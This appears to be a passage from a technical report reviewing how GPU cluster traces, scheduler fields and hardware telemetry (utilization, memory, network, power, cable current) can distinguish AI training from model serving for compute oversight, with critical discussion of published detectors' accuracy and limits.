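Knowing who submitted a job can help classify it because people tend to repeat the same kind of work. A few users also account for much of the activity. On PAI, the top 5 percent of users, or roughly 65 people, submitted about 77 percent of the instances. On Helios, the top 5 percent used 45 to 60 percent of the GPU time. Knowing what these users worked on would make a large part of the workload easier to identify.

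Inferring a job's type from the account's other jobs works less well on research clusters. Yang and colleagues contrast CloudBrain-I with company clusters, where one user's jobs tend to be alike. Most of CloudBrain-I's 520 users are students and researchers, and several members of a research group may share an account while running different kinds of jobs. Students also come and go, so an account's past jobs may differ from its current ones.

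The user field also makes a classifier easy to overrate, because the classifier can memorise who usually trains models, which helps little with a new user's jobs. As with repeated jobs, a fair test would keep all of a user's jobs in either the training set or the test set.

Acme requires even more care because its job types depend partly on the submitting division. A classifier that predicts them from the user may simply reproduce the way the laboratory assigned the labels.

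Access is another difficulty. For example, account records were withheld from the *TRACE artifact*. An auditor with legal powers might see such records, but independent researchers would struggle to check the auditor's method on the same data.

### Repetition and the program

Many jobs on a production cluster are repeats of earlier ones. PAI's task names and identifiers couldn't be used to find these repeats because the system generates new ones for every submission. Weng and colleagues instead used information that stays the same when someone reruns a task: the script that starts the program, its command-line parameters, and the places where it reads and writes data. They put these through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code and always gives the same code for the same input. They called the result a group tag.

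The 65 percent of PAI tasks that ran at least five times were probably automated, but they were not necessarily training models. Some users retrained their models periodically, while others collected incoming requests and ran a trained model on the whole batch at intervals of minutes to days. Weng and colleagues show three such batch-inference tasks, all using BERT, that ran regularly for a week and took about the same time on each run.

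The group tag lets an analyst apply what is known about one task to its repeats. If Alibaba established that one task was training, every other task with the same tag would very probably be training too. But the tag alone doesn't show what the program does. A user who changed a parameter could also give a repeat a different tag, since even a small change to the input normally produces a different hash.

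Weng and colleagues tested how well the group tag predicts a task's duration. The test doesn't cover the task's type, but it shows how much the tag adds to the other fields. They took tasks that recurred at least five times, used 80 percent of them to build a decision tree from the group tag, the user and the resources requested, and tested it on the rest. The tree's predictions were within 25 percent of the true duration for 78 percent of instances, and the group tag improved accuracy more than any other field. The result applies only to recurring tasks, which are the easiest to predict from history.

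On Helios, Hu and colleagues predicted GPU time, which is duration multiplied by the number of GPUs. Their method combines two estimates of duration. The first comes from similar past jobs:

- If the user is new, it is the average duration of all past jobs that requested the same number of GPUs.
- If the user is known but the job's name is unlike any that user has submitted before, it is the average for that user's jobs with the same number of GPUs.
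- If the user has submitted jobs with similar names, it is an average of those jobs that gives more weight to recent ones.

The second estimate comes from a large set of decision trees that also use the submission time and the group whose GPUs the job will run on. The method takes a weighted average of the two estimates and multiplies it by the number of GPUs requested.

Hu and colleagues built the model on jobs from April to August and tested it on September's. They used its predictions to choose which job to run next in a simulation, but don't report its prediction error in a form comparable with the PAI result. The average time from submission to completion fell by a factor of 1.5 to 6.5 compared with running jobs in order of arrival. In three of the four clusters, the method did slightly better than a scheduler that knew every job's exact duration and always ran the shortest first. This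 was possible because the predictions also took account of how many GPUs a job would occupy, and a short job that uses hundreds of GPUs can hold up many smaller ones.

Good scheduling therefore doesn't prove that the predictions were accurate. Microsoft had not released job names for Philly, so the researchers simulated scheduling there by giving jobs random priorities with errors similar to those on Helios. The average completion time was still only about 9 percent longer than with exact durations. A scheduler can tolerate many wrong predictions if it usually puts short jobs ahead of long ones, but a regulator needs to be right about individual jobs.

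Wang and colleagues went further and used the source code. A language model reads a job's files and extracts details such as the model's name, the dataset and the number of training steps. Their system then finds past jobs with similar details and averages their durations. They tested it on 500 language-model training jobs from a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The error was below 100 percent for 85.7 percent of the estimates, compared with 27.7 percent for a method that relied on details such as the user and job name.

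This is a large improvement, but an error below 100 percent is a loose standard. An estimate of one minute for a ten-hour job would meet it, and many of the estimates had errors close to 100 percent. All 500 jobs also used the same code base, which probably made similar jobs easier to find. The test also doesn't show whether the method can tell training from inference, because every job was a training job.

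In both comparisons, information about the program was more useful than the ordinary scheduler fields. *ATLAS* provides a public benchmark for this kind of prediction on PAI, using user tags and resource requests. Anyone who can read a job's source code doesn't need to infer its type, because the code usually shows whether the program updates a model's parameters. Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft, SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory had the code for every job on their own clusters. A company that rents GPUs to outside customers normally doesn't have their code, and a regulator may receive only what that company can see.

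A group tag might be a compromise, since it would let a provider show that two jobs ran the same program without sharing the code. But the provider would need the customer's scripts and parameters to calculate the tag. Customers who rent whole servers often start their programs themselves, so the provider may have a record of only one long rental, even if many different jobs ran during it.

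## Telling training from serving with utilization, memory and network readings

When the scheduler's record shows only one long rental, hardware readings are the main evidence of what the machines were doing. The simplest rule classifies a busy GPU as training and a lightly used one as serving, because training can run without a break while an online service waits for requests. Most of the relevant measurements come from studies of efficiency, so they rarely include error rates, but they do show where the rule fails.

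### What the readings measure

A GPU does its work by running kernels, which are functions that run on many pieces of data at once. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* reference page defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running. A program can therefore show 100 percent utilization while using only one of an A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors, as Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*.

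The sample period is also short, between a sixth of a second and one second, so a monitor that takes this reading every 20 seconds covers at most a twentieth of the time unless it collects more samples in between.

Newer monitoring software offers several other readings.

| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which any kernel was running |
| SM activity | Share of cycles in which a streaming multiprocessor had at least one group of threads active, averaged over the chip |
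| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the units for matrix multiplication were working |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which the GPU's memory was moving data |
| Memory in use | Share of the GPU's memory that programs hold |
| Network traffic | Data entering and leaving a server each second |

The three activity readings come from NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* gives short definitions of them. The readings are better than GPU utilization but still crude. A group of threads counts as active even while it waits for data. According to NVIDIA, the readings are averages over an interval and don't identify which kernel caused a value. A GPU with 40 percent SM activity could be training a model, running one or simulating a fluid.

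Many traces lack these finer readings. NVIDIA added some to NVML in October 2022, but only for Hopper chips, such as the H100, and later generations, according to Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*. Philly's GPUs reported only whether any part of the chip was active, so Jeon and colleagues call their figures an "upper bound" on real use. MIT Supercloud's readings are much more frequent, but Sheinberg and colleagues note that they have the same defect.

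Memory readings need particular care because "memory utilization" can mean two things. In NVIDIA's library, it is the share of time during which the GPU was reading or writing its memory. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for how full the memory was. ALCF, the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, records both. A cut-off fitted to one reading will give meaningless results if applied to the other.

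### Training that leaves GPUs half idle

Every job in Philly was training, so the trace is a good test of whether training keeps GPUs busy. Jeon and colleagues found a mean utilization of 52 percent, even with a counter that overstates use. The mean was 59 percent for 8-GPU jobs and 40 percent for 16-GPU jobs. For successful 16-GPU jobs, the median reading was 45 percent, so a rule that required 50 percent utilization for training would have misclassified at least half of those readings. Failed jobs had a higher mean utilization (60 percent) than successful ones (52 percent).

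Utilization in distributed training is low partly because GPUs wait while they exchange gradients. Philly's largest servers had eight GPUs, so a 16-GPU job had to use the network. Mean utilization for these jobs was 43.7 percent on two servers, 40.9 percent on four and 28.6 percent on eight. Jobs on four or eight servers also shared those servers with other users' jobs.

The jobs in that comparison may have differed in other ways, so Jeon and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition model, on two P100 GPUs with batches of 32 images. They changed only where the GPUs were and what else was running nearby.

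| Placement of the job | GPU utilization | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPUs in one server | 57.7% | 114.8 |
| One GPU in each of two servers | 49.6% | 98.0 |
| Two servers, each also running another job | 37.5% | 75.6 |
| Two servers, with two other jobs also communicating between them | 36.5% | 74.1 |

Moving the same program from one server to two lowered the reading by 8 points, and other jobs running on the same servers lowered it by another 13. The user's settings also affect the reading. Doubling the batch size raised the single-server reading to 71.1 percent.

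In all four placements, the job processed about two images per second for each percentage point of utilization, so utilization was a good measure of this program's speed. It would not reliably identify an unknown program, because the same low reading could come from slow training or from a service with few requests.

A researcher using the PAI trace can partly account for the effect of other instances on the same machine. Alibaba reports, for each instance, the average number of instances that shared its machine and the machine's overall CPU and GPU use. A classifier could use these fields to estimate whether crowding was likely to have caused a low reading.

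High utilization doesn't establish that a job is training a model either. Sencan and colleagues studied 118,276 jobs from July 2024 on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer used for many kinds of science. About 63 percent of the jobs reached at least 75 percent GPU utilization at some point, even if only briefly, and they accounted for 80 percent of the node-hours (a node-hour is one server in use for one hour). A monitor that treated high peaks as training would therefore flag most of the work on a machine built largely for simulations and data analysis.

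### The same kind of model, trained and run on one cluster

PAI lets us compare training and serving for the same kind of model in one cluster. If we instead compared Philly with a cluster that only served models, any difference might come from the hardware, the operator or the models. More than 6.7 percent of PAI's tasks involved models that predict whether a person will click on an advertisement. Weng and colleagues found that about 25 percent of the instances in these tasks trained the models and 75 percent ran them.

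GPU use hardly separated training from inference. More than 75 percent of the instances used less than a tenth of a GPU, and use was low in both groups. Labeling every instance as inference would already be correct three times out of four, and GPU readings this low probably could not improve much on that.

CPU use separated training and inference instances better. The inference instances used more CPU because they had to process a large, continuous stream of data. Weng and colleagues examined three of the inference instances in detail and found that they spent about 80 percent of their running time fetching and preparing the next batch on CPUs, and only about 10 percent on GPU operations. They show CPU use as two overlapping distributions but don't give an error rate for any cut-off. Outsiders can't easily calculate one, because the public tag for these jobs doesn't record whether an instance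 was training.

The direction of this difference may not hold elsewhere. On ASI, training tasks used a larger share of their requested CPU cores than either kind of inference, and they requested more cores per GPU than inference. A rule fitted to PAI's click-prediction jobs, in which high CPU use points to inference, could misclassify tasks on ASI.

PAI also had training jobs that ran mostly on CPUs. Graph neural networks, which learn from connections such as those between shoppers and products, accounted for about 2 percent of instances. Sampling and preparing the graph took between 30 and 90 percent of each training iteration, depending on the model, and PAI ran these steps on CPUs because it was cheaper.

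Reinforcement-learning jobs are harder to classify. Most instances in PAI's reinforcement-learning tasks ran simulations to produce data for training on GPUs, and these instances used the CPU and network heavily but the GPU very little. About 72 percent of the tasks had at least ten instances that started together. A monitor would have to group the instances by job before classifying them. If it classified each instance separately, it would probably label most of the job as something other than training, even though the whole job existed to train a model.

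### Readings by job type on ASI

ASI's users stated whether each job was training, inference or development, so its readings can be compared directly by type. Li and colleagues found that training tasks had the highest utilization of CPUs, main memory, GPU compute units and GPU memory, and development tasks had the lowest. Median SM utilization for online inference was 6 percent, with 30 percent of GPU memory in use.

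This seems to support the rule that busy GPUs are training, but offline inference complicates it. Online and offline inference both run a finished model, yet their SM utilization differed sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to how work arrives, since online inference follows users' requests and offline inference runs in batches. SM utilization therefore seems to indicate whether a job waits for requests, which neither training nor offline inference has to do.

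Online services also differ considerably from one another. Generative models used 94 percent of GPU memory but 5 percent of SM capacity, while conventional neural networks used 20 percent of memory and 6 percent of SM capacity. In a separate comparison of popular models, however, the language model Qwen had a median SM utilization of 26 percent, which was 2.7 times the figure for click prediction (roughly 10 percent) and 9.6 times the figure for BERT (roughly 3 percent).

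It is unclear why generative services as a whole show 5 percent when Qwen shows 26 percent. The two figures may cover different services, or give different weight to large and small ones. A classifier with a 20 percent cut-off, which looks safe if generative serving usually shows 5 percent, would label more than half of the Qwen tasks as training.

Jobs other than serving can also have low SM utilization. Sheinberg and colleagues sampled 319 A100s on a Princeton research cluster ten times a second and analysed ten days of data from fall 2024, covering 7,399 jobs. Chemistry and chemical engineering were the heaviest users. Half the jobs averaged below 5 percent SM utilization, which is lower than the median for online inference on ASI. Among single-GPU jobs that ran for more than eight hours, a third averaged above 50 percent. An unknown job at 5 percent utilization might be a service, but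 on a cluster like this it could equally be a small simulation or a job that barely used the GPU it reserved.

Changes in utilization over time are more informative than the average. In ASI, SM utilization followed a daily cycle for online inference but not for training. For offline inference, it followed a weekly cycle, with a sharp fall at the weekend. Detecting the daily difference requires utilization data, because users requested more GPUs during the day for both training and online inference.

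The daily cycle is only useful for long jobs. The median ASI job lasted five hours, and 90 percent of high-priority tasks finished within about a day. If a job runs from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m., we can't tell whether it would have slowed down at night. This matters less to a regulator interested in runs that last weeks or months.

Alibaba's reuse of idle GPUs can also hide the daily cycle. Users can place an online service on standby when demand is low. ASI then suspends the service's main process and reassigns its GPUs to low-priority jobs until the service needs them again. Around midnight, services release up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and other jobs use 90 percent of that time on average. The service's own readings still fall at night, but the GPU's readings may not. Someone who has the GPU's readings but no record of which job was running could mistake a daytime service and a nighttime batch job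 for one continuous run.

### The effect of model type

Job types on ASI differ partly because they run different kinds of models. Generative AI accounts for 71 percent of training, while recommendation models account for 63 percent of online inference. Generative models tend to be larger, so they need more memory and more often have to be split across servers. A classifier that appears to separate training from online inference may therefore be separating large generative models from small recommendation models.

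Suppose a detector recognised generative models perfectly but could not tell training from inference. It would flag 71 percent of ASI's training and about 30 percent of online inference, where Li and colleagues put the share of conventional models at roughly 70 percent. Anyone who tested it on only those two job types might wrongly conclude that it had learned something about training. It would also flag almost all offline inference, which is 98 percent generative.

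Model type can have a large effect on GPU use, as PAI shows. About 6.4 percent of its tasks used advanced language models such as BERT, some for training and others for inference. Around 40 percent of the instances in these tasks requested more than one GPU and used over 0.4 of a GPU's computing power, while the median for all PAI instances was 0.042. Click prediction had low GPU use in both training and inference.

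A fair test would compare training with inference for one type of model at a time. This is possible with the ASI trace because each job is labeled with both a job type and a model type. A regulator would benefit most from comparing generative training with the two kinds of generative inference. Li and colleagues give utilization for all training together, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much of the difference would remain within a model type.

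### Memory

Training has to store gradients and intermediate results as well as the model, so memory in use should help distinguish it from serving. But programs often hold memory they aren't using. Software that serves language models commonly reserves most of a GPU's free memory at startup for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier text so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The GPU then appears almost full whether the service is handling hundreds of requests or none.

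Reserved memory may partly explain why generative services on ASI showed 94 percent of memory in use but so little SM activity. A reading like ALCF's can't confirm this or rule it out, because it adds reserved and allocated memory together. A GPU whose memory looks full may therefore be training a large model, or serving a much smaller one with a lot of memory set aside for requests.

A constant memory reading isn't a sign of serving either. Sheinberg and colleagues describe a 16-GPU job, probably training an AI model, whose memory use stayed at 50 percent for hours. Training repeats the same steps with batches of similar size, so memory use may hardly change once the program has the memory it needs.

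Low memory use is common in all kinds of work. On Perlmutter, 37 percent of jobs never used more than 15 percent of a GPU's memory. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports that 55 percent of jobs requesting 80-gigabyte GPUs never used more than half of the memory.

A program is memory-bound if moving data limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Language models are often memory-bound when they write answers, but the same study classed 81 percent of all jobs on its system as memory-bound. A rule that labeled memory-bound jobs as serving would therefore mislabel most scientific computing.

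### Network traffic

Network traffic is more directly connected to training, because GPUs that train one model together have to exchange gradients, which inference doesn't compute. This fits the heavy traffic on ASI's training-only servers, although Li and colleagues could measure traffic only per server, not per job.

Model type affects this result too. Li and colleagues attribute the heavy traffic to the generative models used in most ASI training, which are split across servers. Serving such a model can also require a fast network. ASI devotes up to 12,000 GPUs a day to services that split prefill and decode between two groups of GPUs, and the second group can't start decoding until it receives the KV cache from the first.

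Readings of traffic between servers also miss training that fits inside one server. Weng and colleagues tested an image classifier with 100,000 possible outputs, which made its gradients very large. It trained about ten times faster on eight GPUs joined by NVLink than on eight without it. Users of such models have good reason to keep the job on one server, where a network reading won't detect even a very heavy exchange of gradients. To detect that exchange, a monitor would also need readings from the links between the GPUs.

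The timing of network traffic may reveal more than the amount. The 16-GPU Princeton job used four servers and filled its 100-gigabit network connection for two seconds at a time. In every seven-second cycle, its GPUs were idle for about one second, presumably while they waited for each other. The cycle repeated for 12 hours with almost no variation. A monitor that averaged over a minute would record steady traffic and GPUs that were never idle.

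Regular traffic doesn't prove that a job is training. Sheinberg and colleagues also found a neuroscience job whose traffic repeated about every 17 minutes, with smaller bursts each minute, and a psychology job with bursts every 10 and 60 seconds. They don't say whether these jobs trained models. Scientific simulations often exchange results after each step, which would produce similarly regular traffic. The sample is also small, since only seven of the cluster's jobs used more than one server.

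### Idle phases inside running jobs

Pauses much longer than the one-second ones in the Princeton job are common, and their total length is the clearest measured difference between serving and other work. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) took readings every second from 756 GPUs on a university cluster between 4 February and 7 March 2026. They counted a GPU as idle during execution if a program was loaded but, for at least five seconds, every compute and memory reading stayed below 5 percent and communication stayed below one gigabyte per second.

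Among jobs that lasted two hours or more, GPUs used for online serving were idle for 61 percent of the time that a program was loaded, compared with 13 percent for training and 12 percent for batch inference. Idle time therefore distinguished online serving from the other two, but it did not help distinguish training from batch inference. Lei and colleagues assigned the job types from keywords in the job records and intended them only as a rough grouping, so some jobs may be in the wrong group.

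These are group averages, and the values for individual jobs overlap between groups. About 25.2 percent of the long jobs were idle for more than a fifth of their running time, but only 14.6 percent were confirmed as serving. Even if that idle group included every confirmed serving job, a rule that labeled the whole group as serving would have a precision of at most 58 percent (14.6 divided by 25.2).

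A busy service can also look like training. Lei and colleagues replayed recorded patterns of requests to commercial services on L40S GPUs running an open 13-billion-parameter language model. The GPUs were idle 76 percent of the time with requests from a Microsoft coding service, but only 14 percent with requests from a Qwen chat service, which is almost the same as for training on the university cluster. The replay and cluster figures aren't strictly comparable, because only the replays counted gaps shorter than five seconds. Without those gaps, the chat service would have appeared even less idle.

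Idle phases lower any average over a job's whole life. On the university cluster, GPUs assigned to long jobs had no program loaded for 24 percent of the time, for instance while the job downloaded a model. They had a program loaded but idle for another 15 percent, and were active for 61 percent. A GPU that ran at 80 percent whenever it was active would average about 49 percent over a job with this pattern. Idle time may lower PAI's published averages in the same way.

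The median idle phase lasted nine seconds, so readings averaged over a minute would show most idle phases as moderate activity. One in a hundred lasted 14 minutes or more. Nearly half of all idle phases followed heavy data transfers between the GPU and the rest of its server, which suggests that the program was waiting for data. That can happen in training as easily as in serving.

### Which signals add the most

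None of these studies tested all the readings against each other on the same labelled jobs, so any ranking is a judgement. Ordered by how much each would add for someone looking for training, they are:

1. Idle time and how it changes over days. This is the best way to set aside online services, especially those with uneven demand. It doesn't separate training from offline inference, and a service with constant demand may pass for training.
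2. Traffic between servers and between GPUs. This is the only reading tied to a step that inference lacks. It could pick out training from offline inference when the inference model fits on one GPU and has little to send. It is less useful for models that need several GPUs in either case.
3. The average level of SM or tensor activity. Much of the difference between job types probably comes from idle time, so the average may add little once a monitor has measured that separately. It also depends on the model and the job's placement.
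4. CPU use. This helped with click prediction on PAI, but the difference ran the other way on ASI. It is worth using only where someone has checked it for the same kind of model on the same cluster.
5. Memory in use. This mostly reflects the size of the model and how the software reserves space.
6. The average of the coarse GPU utilization counter. Any of the finer compute readings is better. But the counter is reliable when it shows zero, because no kernel is running, so a monitor that has nothing else can still use it to measure idle time.

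The first two signals complement each other, and scheduler fields such as priority and duration may further help identify the job type. The hardest remaining case is offline inference with a large generative model across many GPUs. It can keep the GPUs as busy as training does, with no daily cycle and plenty of network traffic. To tell the two apart, a monitor would probably need to detect the phases that repeat in each training iteration, which requires much more frequent readings than most of these clusters collect.

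## Training a detector on second-by-second hardware recordings

The monitors that produced the company traces took readings only every 15 to 60 seconds, too rarely to show the phases of a training step. In 2026, two pairs of researchers instead ran programs of known type on GPUs they controlled and recorded the hardware much more often. Each pair trained a detector on its own recordings. One detector classified 97 percent of the test data correctly, and the other 98 percent.

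### What slow readings hide

A step in a large training run takes one to ten seconds, according to Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, who study how such runs affect the power grid. In each step, all the GPUs compute at close to full power, then drop towards idle while they exchange gradients. The estimate of step length draws on measurements by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, who found power swings that repeated every second or so to every few tens of seconds.

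Suppose an H100 takes two seconds per step, drawing 700 watts for 1.6 seconds while it computes and 100 watts for 0.4 seconds while it communicates. Chaudhary and colleagues assume the same power levels and proportions, although a real GPU's power doesn't drop quite so far. The values a monitor records depend on how often it takes a reading and on whether each reading is an average or a snapshot of one moment.

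| Reading | What the monitor records |
|---|---|
| Average over each minute | 580 watts every time |
| Average over each 15 seconds | Between 572 and 588 watts |
| Snapshot every 20 seconds | The same value every time, either 700 or 100 watts |
| Snapshot every second | Either 700 watts throughout, or 700 and 100 in turn |
| Snapshot ten times a second | About 16 readings at 700 watts, then four at 100 |

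To detect a rhythm reliably, a monitor needs more than two readings per cycle, or more than one a second for a two-second step. Because real steps vary slightly in length, snapshots every 20 seconds would drift between the high and low phases and could show a slow rhythm that doesn't exist. The low phase can also be shorter than in this example. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes a run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which the low phase took up only about 14 percent of each step.

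Shanghai AI Laboratory read hardware counters on Acme every 15 seconds, and every millisecond when examining one large pretraining run. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that the millisecond recordings showed compute units sitting idle during communication. They also showed that a newer way of splitting the model reduced this idle time, which made training about 16 percent faster. The 15-second readings were too far apart to show where in the training step the time was lost.

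Taking readings more often helps only if the sensor is fast enough. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the power sensors built into more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. On the H100, the default reading is an average over one second, so a monitor that polled it ten times a second would still record a flat line if each training step took exactly one second. On both the A100 and the H100, the sensor measures power for only a quarter of the running time. The same short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts.

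### What slow readings still show

Infrequent readings can still give a good estimate of average activity. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a test on a GB200, a recent NVIDIA chip. The researchers recorded the chip's clock speed and tensor activity every second for 3,000 seconds of matrix multiplication, then recalculated its efficiency from readings 5 to 30 seconds apart. The longer gaps added little error as long as the calculation covered at least several minutes.

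An average can still mislead if it covers the wrong period. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of language-model serving, used readings taken every 60 seconds. Averaged over whole jobs, SM activity was 21 percent and power was 132 watts, compared with 51 percent and 189 watts during serving. The whole-job averages were lower because they included the time the software took to start.

Memory use also changes slowly enough for a 15-second monitor to record its usual level. It often climbs while a program loads and then levels off. The monitor will record the plateau but may take only two or three readings during the climb. Energy is average power multiplied by time, so measuring it doesn't require detailed readings of each step either, although gaps in the sensor's readings add some error.

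### Training and serving at ten readings a second

Faster recordings reveal patterns that a detector could use. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power about ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs, with the model and settings known for each. In fine-tuning, the forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one. Whenever the program saved a checkpoint, power fell almost to the level of an idle GPU.

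Serving also had a rhythm, with a short burst of high power during prefill and a longer stretch of lower power during decode. When the researchers kept the number of requests constant, many requests started and finished at about the same time, so the pattern repeated with each new batch. A detector that treated any regular rhythm as training would therefore misclassify some steady serving jobs.

Fine-tuning dropped to idle at every save, while steady serving never did. But the programs saved every four steps by default, probably far more often than in a production run. Serving also dropped to idle when requests were sparse or came in bursts. The pattern of requests affected the shape of the power curve more than the model, the GPU or any other setting the researchers varied did.

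### A detector that reads NVML once a second

Researchers had already trained classifiers on MIT Supercloud readings, mainly to recognise model families. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, wanted to know whether a GPU was training any model at all. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre chip. The program trained a model in 867 runs, ran one without training it in 352, and did other work in the remaining 185, including scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

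They recorded nine NVML readings once a second: GPU utilization, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Collecting these doesn't measurably slow the program and reveals nothing about its code or data. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari report that a detailed profiling tool used in another monitoring proposal adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a program's running time.

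They cut each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each. Most were simple statistics, such as the average, spread and highest value of each reading. Others described change over time, including how fast memory use rose and how often the GPU switched between busy and idle. Some measured autocorrelation, or how closely a series of readings matches a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds. A random forest with 400 trees then classified each window as training or not.

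To test the forest, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. All windows from one run stayed in the same group. Over 26,496 windows, accuracy was 98.2 percent, recall 98.9 percent, precision 97.4 percent and the false-positive rate 3.06 percent. These figures imply that training workloads made up just over half the windows. Precision would be lower on a cluster where they were rarer. Accuracy falls when a workload is disguised, and the 98.2 percent appears to cover disguised and ordinary runs together.

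The detector must get most of its information from the counters' typical levels, how much they vary and how they relate to each other. It probably doesn't depend on following individual training steps, because many steps on small models take less than a second, which is too short for these readings to resolve. Shortening the window to five seconds, which leaves only about five readings from each counter, also barely changed accuracy, which was still 98.15 percent.

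Combinations of readings matter a great deal, because logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached just 89.8 percent on the same data. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a single measure, the amount of arithmetic a program does per byte moved to or from memory. They tested 286 configurations of inference and similar forward-only work on an H100, and 101 fell within the range for training. Language-model prefill matched training almost exactly.

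The drawback of relying on levels is that the forest could learn how much power or memory particular models use on particular GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also describe a two-stage version. The first stage uses all the features to decide whether a program is machine learning. If it is, the second stage decides whether the program is training, using only features that describe patterns, not absolute levels.

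They also tested the detector on unfamiliar hardware by holding out each of nine GPU models in turn and training on the other eight. Its accuracy was 99.8 percent on the B200 and 100 percent on the rest. It did much worse when trained on a single GPU model and tested on another. Accuracy was consistently above 90 percent when both were data-centre models, but often below 50 percent when the detector was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre one.

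The near-perfect results are probably easier to achieve than they look. Many of the same programs ran on several GPU models, so the forest's training data lacked the test hardware but probably included most of the test programs. Another test, using only ordinary programs, left out one program at a time, and average accuracy was still high at 97.6 percent. That test is closer to monitoring customers' own code.

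### Why training takes more energy, and why that isn't enough

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy-based features to become more important, because the extra computation in training is unavoidable. In a typical layer, the forward pass multiplies the inputs by the parameters once. The backward pass requires two multiplications of about the same size, one to compute how the error depends on the parameters and one to compute how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is used in the previous layer's backward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic, and roughly three times as much energy, as processing it with the finished model.

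The link between arithmetic and energy is well supported. *LLM-PowerTrace* found that, for one fine-tuning method on H200s, a linear fit between the two explained 99.2 percent of the variation in energy per step.

But the argument compares equal numbers of tokens, and someone who sees only the hardware readings doesn't know how many tokens the GPU processed. Suppose a certain GPU uses one joule to process a token and three to train on it. At 600 watts, it uses 600 joules a second, so the same power reading could mean that it is processing 600 tokens a second or training on 200.

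Even a token count might not settle the question, because the three-to-one ratio isn't fixed. In LoRA, most parameters stay frozen, so the backward pass can skip one of the two multiplications for them. A training step then takes only about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The energy used per token varies far more in inference. In the LLM-PowerTrace recordings, serving one request at a time used 17 to 72 times as much energy per generated token as serving 256 at once. Inefficient serving could therefore use more energy per token than efficient training.

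Power also hardly rises once a GPU nears its limit, in training or in serving. Extra work makes the job take longer instead. Vercellino and colleagues expect offline inference to run close to maximum power, and online serving to use less on average and vary more. Like SM utilization, power may therefore help rule out online services, but not offline inference.

### A detector that measures current in the power cable

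NVML readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a regulator would need some protection against false readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that software by clamping a current probe around the power cable of a single H200. The probe picks up the magnetic field from changes in the current but can't measure a steady level, so the detector has to rely on fluctuations.

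The dataset contained 930 five-second recordings, each taken at 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 covered 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Each model was recorded ten times running inference and ten times running each of three kinds of training. The other 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI programs, such as sorting, copying memory and leaving the GPU idle. Most of the training recordings used the same batch size as inference, so the detector could not simply learn that training used larger batches.

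Gargiulo and Kulp used a two-stage random forest to classify recordings, first as AI or other work, and then the AI recordings as training or inference. Most of its 30 features described how the signal's power was spread across frequencies. They tested it on models that they had left out of its training data. It was 97 percent accurate across the three classes of training, inference and other work, compared with 55 percent for labeling every recording as training.

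The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. Because the update needs little arithmetic, it appears as a brief, deep dip in the signal, with most of its remaining activity at low frequencies. The dip is more specific to training than high power or a regular rhythm, because inference doesn't update parameters.

The probe's speed was largely unnecessary, because almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, 256 times fewer, accuracy was still 94.6 percent. But that rate is tens of thousands of times higher than the NVML detector's, and they didn't test the rates in between, so their result doesn't show whether ten or a hundred readings a second would be enough to find the update.

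They also chose settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. For three models, they had to shorten the training cycle to fit into five seconds. In a production run with ten-second steps, many five-second recordings would contain no update, so a monitor would need to record for longer.

The inference recordings have a more serious gap, because they contain only prefill and leave out decode, which takes up much of the time in ordinary language-model serving. Prefill is a demanding test in one way, since it closely resembles the forward pass of training. But decode, like the parameter update, depends mainly on memory speed, so the detector might mistake some of it for an update. These recordings can't be used to measure how often that would happen.

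### How the recordings differ from a production cluster

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs, all in one server, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU. A training run above the American state thresholds would need tens of thousands of GPUs, spread over many servers. Such a run might be easier to recognise because of its scale. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows power readings from eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model together, and the power draw of all eight regularly dropped at the same moments. A monitor with readings from every server could look for these shared drops.

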